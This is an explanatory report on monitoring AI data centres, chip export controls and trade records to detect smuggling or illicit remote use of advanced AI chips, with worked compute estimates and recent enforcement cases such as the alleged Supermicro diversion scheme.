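# Monitoring large AI data centres to detect illicit use of advanced chips

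## Which uses of AI chips are illicit, and who looks for them

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, and US firms, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the strongest chips. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of them to China and several other countries. Some have gone there anyway, through intermediaries and false paperwork, and Chinese firms have also rented the same chips in data centres abroad. Monitoring means looking for traces of such use in customs entries, sales records, buildings, power supply and cooling equipment. An installation large enough to train a leading model leaves many more traces than a handful of chips.

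Whether a use is illicit depends on the model of chip, how the chip reached its user, and who that user is. It also depends on the date, because the rules have changed several times.

### Chips, servers, racks and power

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models; Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, are examples. Accelerators are installed in servers, computers that typically hold eight of them along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Operators mount the servers in racks, metal cabinets with power and network connections. An AI data centre is a building or campus full of these racks, with the electrical and cooling equipment to run them.

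Figures for chip shipments are easy to misread if the unit is unclear. Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) put Nvidia's first planned shipments of the H200 chip to China at 5,000 to 10,000 "modules" of eight chips each, or 40,000 to 80,000 chips. Mistaking modules for chips would understate the total by a factor of eight. For Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, a rack-sized machine with 72 accelerators, the same mistake would understate it by a factor of 72. Nvidia's chief executive once remarked that this system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack, but Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* points out that smugglers route servers through third countries and intermediary companies rather than carrying them by hand.

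Four measures recur in what follows.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | The measure of chip performance in US export rules: peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers | H100: 1,979 × 8 bits = about 15,800 |
| H100-equivalent (H100e) | Computing capacity expressed as the number of H100s with the same peak 8-bit performance | One B200 = about 2.3 H100e |
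| IT power | Electrical power available to the computing equipment, without cooling and other overheads | At about 10 kW per eight-chip server, 10 MW runs about 8,000 H100s |
| Peak PUE | Total facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity | 13 MW ÷ 10 MW = 1.3 |

Whether the law covers a chip depends on its TPP. The main control covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A second test covers some weaker chips that have high performance for their area. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

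Neither TPP nor H100e accounts for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it moves data to and from memory about 40% faster, so it runs many AI tasks more quickly. IT power and peak PUE are useful because an outside observer can often estimate a site's power capacity and, from that, the number of chips it could run.

### How the US controls changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, released its first general rule on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* dates the first restrictions on Nvidia's high-end products to August of that year. Chip designers responded to the rule with products that fell just below its thresholds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule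 a year later to cover them. From November 2023, sellers also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, wherever those companies took delivery.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a much broader rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for favoured countries and buyers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but days before that deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This did not legally rescind the rule, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, although ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported it as a rescission. The text stayed in the regulations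 for another eighteen months.

The delay caused confusion because the 2025 rule had moved the older requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies into a different part of the regulations, so exporters could ask whether it had lapsed too. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it issued guidance that the requirement had applied all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) covers the details. The formal rescission came in a new rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

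That rule mainly covers remote use, but it also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for approved parties.

The date of a shipment in old records therefore matters as much as its contents. Suppose a Singaporean cloud company received 1,000 H100 servers in Malaysia in March 2026. The sale needed no licence if the supplier knew of no forbidden user or use. The same delivery in December 2026 would need one.

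### Why a US chip in China may be lawful

The United States has never barred all of its AI accelerators from sale in China. Nvidia designed the H20, with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, to comply with the export rules then in force, and sold it in China until the US government imposed a licence requirement in April 2025. Hawkins (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that by July the company had assurances that licences would be granted.

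The H200 is a bigger exception because it is a far stronger chip. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into law on 15 January 2026. Before then, BIS applied a "presumption of denial", refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to grant them. It now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The exporter must show, among other things, that the exports will not make US customers wait longer for chips and that shipments to China and Macau do not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test each shipment, or a sample of it, before it leaves.

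In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that chip companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 of the approved chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. An H200 counts as one H100e and an MI325X as somewhat more, so the approvals come to at least 880,000 H100e, enough to use more than a gigawatt of IT power.

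Far fewer chips seem to have arrived in China. A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Mathur found the large orders marked "not shipped". Nvidia has since said that it no longer ships H200s to China. The records therefore show what chips could lawfully be in China, but not how many of them are there.

A photograph of a hall of H200s in Shanghai does not prove a breach, because the owner may hold a licence for every chip. A sighting of B200s would be a serious warning sign, because their TPP of about 36,000 is well over the limit for case-by-case review and BIS would normally refuse a licence. Evidence that chips were re-exported from a third country would be another, because the lenient policy applies only to exports from the United States and re-exports still face a presumption of denial. An H200 that reached Shanghai through Malaysia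 is therefore very unlikely to be licensed, even if an identical chip in the next rack is.

### Three kinds of illicit use

**Diversion**, the classic smuggling case, puts a chip in a forbidden place or with a forbidden buyer. In Texas, investigators broke up a ring that had allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels on shipments with those of an invented company. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of US technology to China, according to Reuters. Diversion can leave evidence in two places, because the chip is missing from the site named in the paperwork and present somewhere else. Serial numbers, delivery records and a visit to the declared address can help detect it.

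Chips can be diverted without entering China. If a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary takes delivery in Johor without a licence, the breach is due to the subsidiary's ownership rather than its location, so the evidence is in company registers. BIS kept the presumption of denial for these overseas subsidiaries even when it relaxed its policy on the H200, so a Chinese firm now has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor.

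**A restricted customer can remotely use chips that are in a lawful place.** For example, a data centre in Malaysia can buy chips openly and rent out their computing power over the internet. BIS had long advised that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice. The practice grew as a result. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report that The Korea Times cites.

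Under the November 2026 rule, supplying or running such a site requires a licence once restricted customers can access more than 12 million aggregate TPP, equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. BIS also maintains that some earlier arrangements were already in breach, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) treats that claim as contestable.

Satellite images and customs data help little in this case. At the power figures above, 750 H100s need about 1 MW and take up a small part of a large building, which looks the same whoever the tenant is. Customer contracts, billing records and the ownership of the companies that sign the contracts show whether the use is illicit.

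A future international agreement could make some uses of AI chips illicit, though no treaty yet limits or registers the chips. If a treaty required every data centre above a certain size to be declared, an undeclared one would be a breach, which could occur in any member country, including the United States. Export records would not be enough to find it, because they contain little information about chips that a country makes and uses at home, such as Huawei's Ascend line in China, and don't show whether a lawful buyer has declared its site. Inspectors would need a starting inventory of chips, factory output figures and some way to search for undeclared data centres. Proving compliance would also be harder than proving smuggling. A smuggling investigation succeeds when it finds one diverted shipment, but inspectors would have to persuade suspicious governments that nothing large was missing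 from the declarations.

### Who watches, and what each can see

BIS has the widest legal powers. It reads licence applications, demands sales records from suppliers and carries out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are in the place the buyer declared and are being used as declared. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes how BIS demanded sales records and carried out end-use checks in its inquiry into the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed.

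But a sale that needs no licence produces no application, and until November 2026 most buyers in South-East Asia needed no licence. The new monthly reports on exempt sales to US-owned recipients supply some of the missing information. They must list the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its total processing performance (TPP), the quantity and the destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). End-use checks are also limited, because in practice they depend on the host government's cooperation.

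Customs services in countries that chips pass through on the way to a restricted destination see the declared goods, weights, values and consignees. US customs often sees none of this, because a chip can go from a foreign factory to its buyer without entering the United States. US rules still cover such a chip if it is made with US technology, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains.

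Transit countries also have their own priorities. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said of the Megaspeed case that his government does not enforce US export controls, though it objects to being used as a conduit. Its investigators are looking at false declarations, which are an offence under Singapore's own law. He added that the chips never entered Singapore. The country where a buyer is registered may therefore have no import record to check. Malaysia's government may soon have more information, because its trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

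Chip and server makers know what they sold, to whom and under which serial numbers, and BIS has tried to get them to look for illicit use. Its May 2025 guidance, which Morgan Lewis summarise, lists warning signs that suppliers should resolve before they ship, such as a customer who cannot confirm that the data centre has the power, cooling and floor space for the order. Under the guidance, sites with room for 10 MW or more of advanced servers deserve extra scrutiny.

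Nvidia also visits customers after delivery and has built software that can indicate which country a chip is running in. It has opposed bills that would make such verification compulsory. A manufacturer loses revenue when it finds a customer breaking the rules, and Nvidia's chief executive said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China. Someone else therefore needs to check the company's assurances, although its records are indispensable.

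Intelligence agencies can draw on intercepted communications, informants and classified satellite imagery, and are probably best placed to learn who is behind a shell company. Much of that material is hard to use in court or show to a foreign government. It also does not always reach export officials, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for BIS to have better access to it.

Journalists and open-source researchers have no power to compel anyone. They use commercial satellite images, planning permits, court filings, company registers and trade data that anyone can buy. Groups such as Epoch AI publish estimates of smuggled chips and of the size of large data centres. Their findings are open to challenge, which is an advantage over secret evidence. But licensing data are normally confidential, which is a serious handicap. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly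 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* notes that the November 2026 release of such data was unusual, and the data cover only six months. For any other period, outside researchers who count US chips in China have no official figure for lawful chips to subtract from their total.

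## Which data centres need the most advanced chips

The world has too many data centres for anyone to check them all. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres had a power capacity above 0.1 MW, enough for about 80 H100s. Most of these run websites, banking systems and email. The case for monitoring only a few is that training the strongest AI models takes so many advanced chips, working so closely together, that only a small number of sites can do it.

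Two papers made versions of this argument in 2023. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed a technical way to check compliance with rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* asked whether states would accept such checks. It considered only AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, because verification looked most feasible there. Baker argued that states could disclose the locations of their large data centres, since nearly all of them already disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities.

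Inspectors under the early nuclear non-proliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. A list of large data centres has the same weakness if smaller or undeclared sites can do the work that monitoring is meant to detect.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that few companies can make these chips, citing *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) among other sources. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Concentrated production makes chips easier to count as they leave the factory, but it does not mean that they all end up in a few buildings.

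### How many chips one training run takes

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the training of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that peak is a reasonable assumption. The calculation then runs as follows:

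- One chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4 = about 396 trillion operations per second.
- 5 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ 396 trillion per second = about 1.26 trillion chip-seconds.
- 1.26 trillion chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 14.6 million chip-days.

A developer who wants to finish in 100 days therefore needs about 146,000 H100s. With 1,000 chips the same run would take 40 years.

The number of chips needed depends on the assumptions, but not enough to change the conclusion. At 30% of peak, the developer would need 195,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes 8-bit numbers to be the usual format for frontier training, and an H100 works twice as fast with them. At 40% of that higher peak, the developer would need about 73,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) for Grok 4, which is within this range.

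The largest sites now exceed these numbers several times over. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, in Memphis, had 1.11 million H100e and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 1.02 million. At the efficiency assumed above, Colossus 2 could finish the example run in 13 days if it did nothing else. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) notes that operators often divide a site among several jobs or customers. A site's total capacity is therefore an upper limit on what any one run there can use.

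### Why the chips sit together, and what that costs

In an ordinary training run, each group of chips processes a share of the data, then the groups combine their results to update the model before the next step. One slow connection can hold up the whole run, so developers pack the chips into dense racks and join the racks with very fast networks. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, a company page about the original Colossus, claims 200,000 GPUs in a single interconnected cluster.

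Racks densely packed with advanced chips need buildings equipped for liquid cooling. Nvidia's 72-chip Grace Blackwell rack is a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kW, according to Epoch AI, compared with about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water. Large equipment outside the building then releases the heat. A buyer without such a building can't run the chips at full power.

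The price also excludes most buyers. Epoch AI estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction, land and utility works. (Its estimate a year earlier was $44 billion.) An installation of 146,000 H100s draws roughly 210 MW of IT power, including about 186 MW for the servers, so it would cost about $8 billion at Epoch's rate.

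Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site costs $8.5 billion a year to run, including equipment depreciation. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

But cost limits small installations much less. At the same rate per megawatt, 750 H100s need about $38 million of capital, which a mid-sized company or a university consortium could raise. Cost therefore keeps the list of sites short only if the threshold is high.

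### How many sites there are at each size

The table shows what different thresholds would mean for the example run. It uses the earlier rule of thumb that 10 MW powers about 8,000 H100s, along with Epoch's cost per gigawatt. The counts for the three smaller sizes include data centres of every kind, most of which probably hold few or no AI chips.

| Threshold | Capital cost if filled with AI servers | Time for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | Data centres above the threshold |
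|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100s (about 1 MW) | $38 million | 53 years | Roughly 1,325 to 30,000 (Koopmanschap and Barten) |
| 10 MW (about 8,000 H100s) | $380 million | 5 years | 335 to 1,325 in 2023 (Pilz and Heim) |
| 100 MW (about 80,000 H100s) | $3.8 billion | 6 months | 110 to 225 in 2023 (Pilz and Heim) |
| 1,000 MW (about 800,000 H100s) | $38 billion | 18 days | 1 known AI data centre in November 2026 (Epoch AI) |

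These counts are rough. Pilz and Heim gave 70% confidence intervals, measured total facility power instead of IT power, and expected to have missed sites in China and smaller company-owned sites. Their work dates from July 2023, before companies had built most of today's large AI sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten still relied on it in 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten had no direct count of installations of about 1 MW, so they placed the number between Pilz and Heim's totals for 10 MW and 0.1 MW. The lower end of that range should be lower, because the true number above 10 MW could be as low as 335.

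Newer data are better for the largest sites. Epoch AI covered 96 AI data centres in November 2026, most of them in the United States. Their combined IT power was 15.1 GW, an average of about 157 MW each. One of them, DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor, Malaysia, matters for export controls. It is the fifth largest in the world by IT power, at 473 MW, and Epoch AI's site-by-site data from June 2026 list neither the owner nor the user of its chips.

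The number of large data centres will grow. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced since early 2021. Many may never open, so the announcements are more useful for deciding where to check for construction than for estimating how many sites are operating.

The best public list of large AI data centres, kept by Epoch AI, probably leaves out about half of the world's AI computing power. The 13 US sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) held about 15% of the computing power delivered to customers by late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the share at 44% for 86 sites in September 2026, and by early December Epoch AI's estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Some of the remaining computing power is in the many sites under 100 MW that Epoch says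 it misses.

### Work that needs far fewer chips

The concentration argument is strongest for training frontier models from scratch. Most other uses of AI chips don't need a large site, and several of them matter to export control officials.

Running a finished model is the clearest case of work that doesn't require anything that looks like a frontier data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two eight-chip servers can hold the whole model with some room to spare. Separate copies of the model don't need to communicate, so an operator can put them in different buildings or countries. Distance to the user also matters little, because Epoch AI finds that a model usually takes far longer to write an answer than the network takes to deliver it. A company with 750 H100s could run more than 40 copies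 of such a model.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular purpose, also takes comparatively little computation. A treaty proposal by Aaron Scher and colleagues, which Koopmanschap and Barten review, would prohibit further training of existing models beyond 10²³ operations. At the efficiency assumed above, 750 H100s could perform that many operations in four days, and 16 could do it in six months. An army could therefore adapt a publicly available model to its own needs without a 100 MW site.

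Reinforcement learning falls in between. The model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the developer updates the model to favour the better ones. Generating the attempts is much like running a finished model, so a developer can do it at several smaller sites and send back only the results. The updates still need a tightly connected cluster. As developers use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning, a smaller share of the work has to happen in one place.

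Many smaller firms also buy the same chips for ordinary commercial reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips belong to named companies. Of the rest, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, both smaller known firms and unknown ones. At 750 chips each, those 3.36 million would fill nearly 4,500 installations. Most are presumably lawful, but a smuggler's customer would be hard to pick out among them.

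### Splitting a run across several sites

A developer who can't find enough power in one place, or who doesn't want to attract attention, could train one model in several data centres. The main difficulty is sending data between them quickly enough. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters and exchange a full set of updates at two bytes per parameter. Sending those 2 terabytes (16 terabits) takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second. If the calculations for each training step also take about 16 seconds, the chips could spend half their time waiting. The developer can buy faster links, send updates while the chips are calculating, or send them less often, though the model may then learn more slowly.

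Lawful developers have a reason to spread training over several locations despite these drawbacks. The original Colossus needed mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough electricity, and Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* suggested in 2025 that developers might distribute training to avoid such problems. Google may already do so routinely. OODA Loop, relaying an industry analysis from 2025, called the company a "master of multi-datacenter-training", but this description is second-hand and includes no figures for how efficient such training is.

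In late 2025 Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain the norm for the next two years, but called this "far from clear". A single site may be cheaper to build and needs only one set of local approvals, and each extra site adds connections that can fail. Splitting the work across sites, however, lets a developer use spare power wherever it is available. Epoch expected the largest training run to need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents by late 2027, and Microsoft's planned Fairwater site to have twice that capacity.

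Epoch AI originally forecast that Fairwater would be fully operational by September 2027, but by November 2026 it expected completion in the second quarter of 2028. Other sites may fill the gap. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest single site would have 2 million H100e in October 2027 and 3.5 million a month later. However, the computing power of the largest site has grown about 3.3 times a year, while the computing power used in frontier training has grown about five times a year. If both trends continue, developers will have to run their chips for longer or use more than one site.

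For monitoring, the number of sites matters more than whether the developer splits the run. Ten sites with 14,600 H100s each could share the example run, and each would need about 20 MW. A search of sites above 100 MW would miss them all, but lowering the threshold to 10 MW would include them. To stay below 750 chips per site, the developer would need about 195 sites, each with a lease, a power supply and a fast connection. That network would be slow and expensive to run, and many more people could disclose it.

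### Using more chips of a weaker kind

A developer can also use a larger number of older or less powerful chips. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, according to Epoch AI. An A100 performs about 300 trillion operations per second, so the example run would take about 480,000 of them. Pilz and Heim report that an Italian supercomputer with around 13,000 A100s has a power capacity of about 10 MW, and at that rate 480,000 would need about 370 MW. The developer would use nearly twice as much electricity as with H100s and have more than three times as many chips to connect and repair. The A100 is also just above the US licensing threshold, so switching to it would not make the purchase legal.

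The H20 that Nvidia made for China has less than a sixth of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). By that measure, the example run would take about 960,000 H20s. An installation of that size would be very hard to hide, but all its chips might be legal.

Chinese chips are a more serious challenge to the premise, because US export records may not include them. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Ascend chips, with Nvidia's 72-chip Grace Blackwell rack. The Huawei system performs nearly twice as many operations per second, so each of its chips does a little over a third as much as one of Nvidia's. It costs about $8 million and uses much more power than the Nvidia rack. Cheaper construction offsets part of the cost. ChinaTalk estimates that a 400 MW data centre costs $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion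 in the United States.

Huawei has already built a large site of this kind in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which runs on Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, or roughly 78,000 H100e. If Huawei's engineers could match the efficiency assumed for the H100, the site could complete the example run in just over six months.

The largest data centres do not always use controlled chips, even in the United States. Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first in the world by electrical power, at 1,037 MW, but only third by computing power. Amazon fills its data centres largely with Trainium, a chip it designed itself. A watcher can infer from a site's size that it could train a frontier model, but needs other evidence to identify which chips it uses.

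### Choosing a threshold

Proposals for international agreements set very different thresholds. Those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from monitoring any group of 16 H100s, in the plan by Scher and colleagues, to a ban above 10²⁰ operations per second, in one by Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre's limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The US thresholds are in between, at about 750 H100s for remote access and 10 MW for the extra checks that BIS recommends to suppliers. Epoch AI generally includes a site if it will reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete, and uses a lower threshold outside the United States.

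The right power threshold depends on which use the monitors want to detect. A 100 MW threshold is enough to detect a frontier training run at a single site, and the resulting list is short enough for a small team to track month by month. Lowering the threshold to 10 MW would also cover a run split among ten sites, but it would add hundreds of data centres, most of which do ordinary work. Below 10 MW, sales records and company ownership are a better starting point than buildings.

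Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. Colossus 2 has about 1,175 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with roughly 800 under the rule of thumb for H100 servers, so a 10 MW limit allows almost 50% more computing power with newer chips. A limit in H100e keeps the permitted computing power constant but covers more sites every year, because the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In Epoch AI's data, only one site had reached 100,000 H100e at the start of 2025, but about two dozen had by early June 2026.

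Raising the limit would keep the list short, but Koopmanschap and Barten give a reason to lower it. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability, so a site too small to train a dangerous model today may be large enough in a few years.

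## Reading chip imports for warning signs

Chip shipments generate paperwork whatever the size of the data centre they go to, so trade records can expose a buyer who keeps every site below 10 MW. But smugglers write some of that paperwork themselves, and none of it shows what the chips are computing. Analysts mostly use trade records to identify buyers to investigate further.

### Five records of one sale

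Suppose a US company sells 100 AI servers to a cloud company in Thailand. Up to five kinds of record may describe the sale.

| Record | What it contains | Who may see it | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's sales ledger | Buyer, delivery address, price, model, serial numbers | The seller, and BIS on demand | At once |
| US export filing | Tariff code, export-control classification, quantity, value, consignee, any licence | US agencies; the public sees only monthly totals | Usually before departure; totals five to six weeks after the month ends |
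| Customs entry | Tariff code, description, origin, value, importer | Customs in the importing country | Around the day of arrival |
| Commercial shipment data | Copies of shipping manifests and, for some countries, customs entries | Anyone who pays | Days to several months |
| Partner-country statistics | Total trade by tariff code, as published by the countries at the other end | Anyone | A month or two to more than a year |

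The sales ledger is the most precise of these records, but it records only the first buyer. If a distributor resells the servers, the maker may never learn who has them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that BIS require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership.

US export filings include a classification number that shows whether the goods are controlled. The number is 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Trade analysts would like to see it, but US law keeps individual filings confidential, and servers shipped from foreign factories have no US export filing.

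Commercial data have a gap for air freight, because the US government releases ocean manifests but not air manifests. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) reports an export enforcement expert's view that smugglers would probably send chips by air. Servers are heavier than loose chips but could also be flown. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 123 kg, and by Grunewald and Aird's calculation a large cargo aircraft could carry about 550 of them.

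The most useful shipment to watch is usually the import into the transit country. That shipment is often lawful on paper, so the buyer has little reason to misdescribe it. The false labels tend to come later, when the goods leave for China. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told reporters that they relabelled chips as tea or toys. But when smugglers ship chips straight out of the United States, the first declaration is already false. In a Texas case, chips travelled as "adapter modules", according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025).

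### How coarse the tariff codes are

Nearly every country uses the same six-digit tariff codes, and none of the codes singles out AI hardware.

| Code | AI goods | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Bare accelerator chips | Processors and controllers of all kinds, including those in cars and washing machines |
| 8471.80 or 8473.30 | Accelerator cards and modules | Gaming graphics cards; parts for almost any computer |
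| 8471.50 | AI servers | Ordinary servers, and desktop computers without a screen or keyboard |
| 8471.49 | Whole racks entered as one system | Other computers sold as complete systems |

Countries add their own digits to the international customs codes, but these often don't separate an AI server from an office server either. Two importers may also put the same accelerator card under different codes.

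Price and weight help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones if the analyst can see individual import entries. In one alleged smuggling attempt, 232 AI servers were to cost $61.8 million, or about $266,000 each. At 123 kg per server, that is roughly $2,200 per kilogram. An ordinary server, assumed to cost $10,000 and weigh 25 kg, would come to $400 per kilogram.

This difference is hard to see in national totals. If a country imports 20,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each in a month and 100 AI servers at $266,000 each, the average price rises only from $10,000 to about $11,300. A few large orders of better-equipped office servers could raise the average by the same amount.

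### Setting a baseline and looking for departures

The analyst starts with the number of servers that the buyer could plausibly run. For example, a hypothetical cloud company that leases 5 MW of IT power can run 500 servers at 10 kW each. Those servers would hold 4,000 H100s and cost about $133 million at the price above. If customs entries show that the company imported $400 million of AI servers in a year, it received about 1,500 of them and would need 15 MW to run them all. The analyst should ask the company where the other 1,000 servers are.

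The accuracy of this calculation depends on its inputs. If the servers held newer chips and cost $400,000 each, the same $400 million would buy 1,000 servers instead of 1,500, though each would draw more power. The company may also have a second site that the analyst doesn't know about. The method also works for whole countries, but less reliably, because public lists of AI data centres are incomplete.

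Four departures from the baseline are worth looking for:

- **A new company with very large orders.** This is weak evidence by itself. Grunewald and Aird thought it would be normal for some small cloud providers to buy tens of thousands of chips, since they serve many customers at once. A new company with no visible customers or funding is more suspicious.
- **Imports beyond the buyer's space and power.** This is the most telling departure, because a server without power is useless to its owner. The usual innocent explanation is that the company bought early and its building is late.
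- **A jump after a rule change.** Smuggling may rise when a lawful route closes. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force. But lawful buyers also hurry to beat deadlines, and the AI Diffusion Rule gave many of them one on 15 May 2025. After the November 2026 rule, it makes sense to look for sudden growth in countries it left out, such as Vietnam and the Philippines.
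- **Export and import figures that disagree.** Suppose one country reports exporting $400 million of servers to a second, which reports importing only $310 million from the first. The $90 million gap would be about 340 AI servers. Import values normally include freight and insurance, so the importer's figure should be slightly higher, not lower. Even so, some of the goods may still be at sea, or customs may have entered them under another code.

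BIS publishes its own list of warning signs, called red flags, as a supplement to the export regulations. The list is for sellers, who cannot protect themselves by refusing to ask questions. Some red flags can also appear in trade records: a customer with little or no business background, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's line of business, an abnormal shipping route, or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Others come up only during the sale, such as when a customer declines routine installation and maintenance or is evasive about whether the goods will be re-exported. The May 2025 guidance added data-centre capacity as a warning sign. The list does not include a surge in a country's imports, which a single seller could hardly detect.

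The order for 232 servers shows that a seller can notice warning signs before anything ships. Prosecutors allege that three people in the United States used fake Thai buyers to obtain servers for China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes their first attempt, a $170 million order for 750 servers in October 2023, which failed because of a company's compliance controls. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the seller, apparently Supermicro, objected in January 2024 that the supposed Thai customer was missing from the emails and that one of the brokers had a company in China. Employees of the chip maker, probably Nvidia, were also suspicious, and the seller put the order on hold. Nothing had shipped, so an analyst would have found no customs entry.

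### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations. At the defendants' direction, a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of these went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, and then to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, the scheme allegedly moved at least $510 million of servers there.

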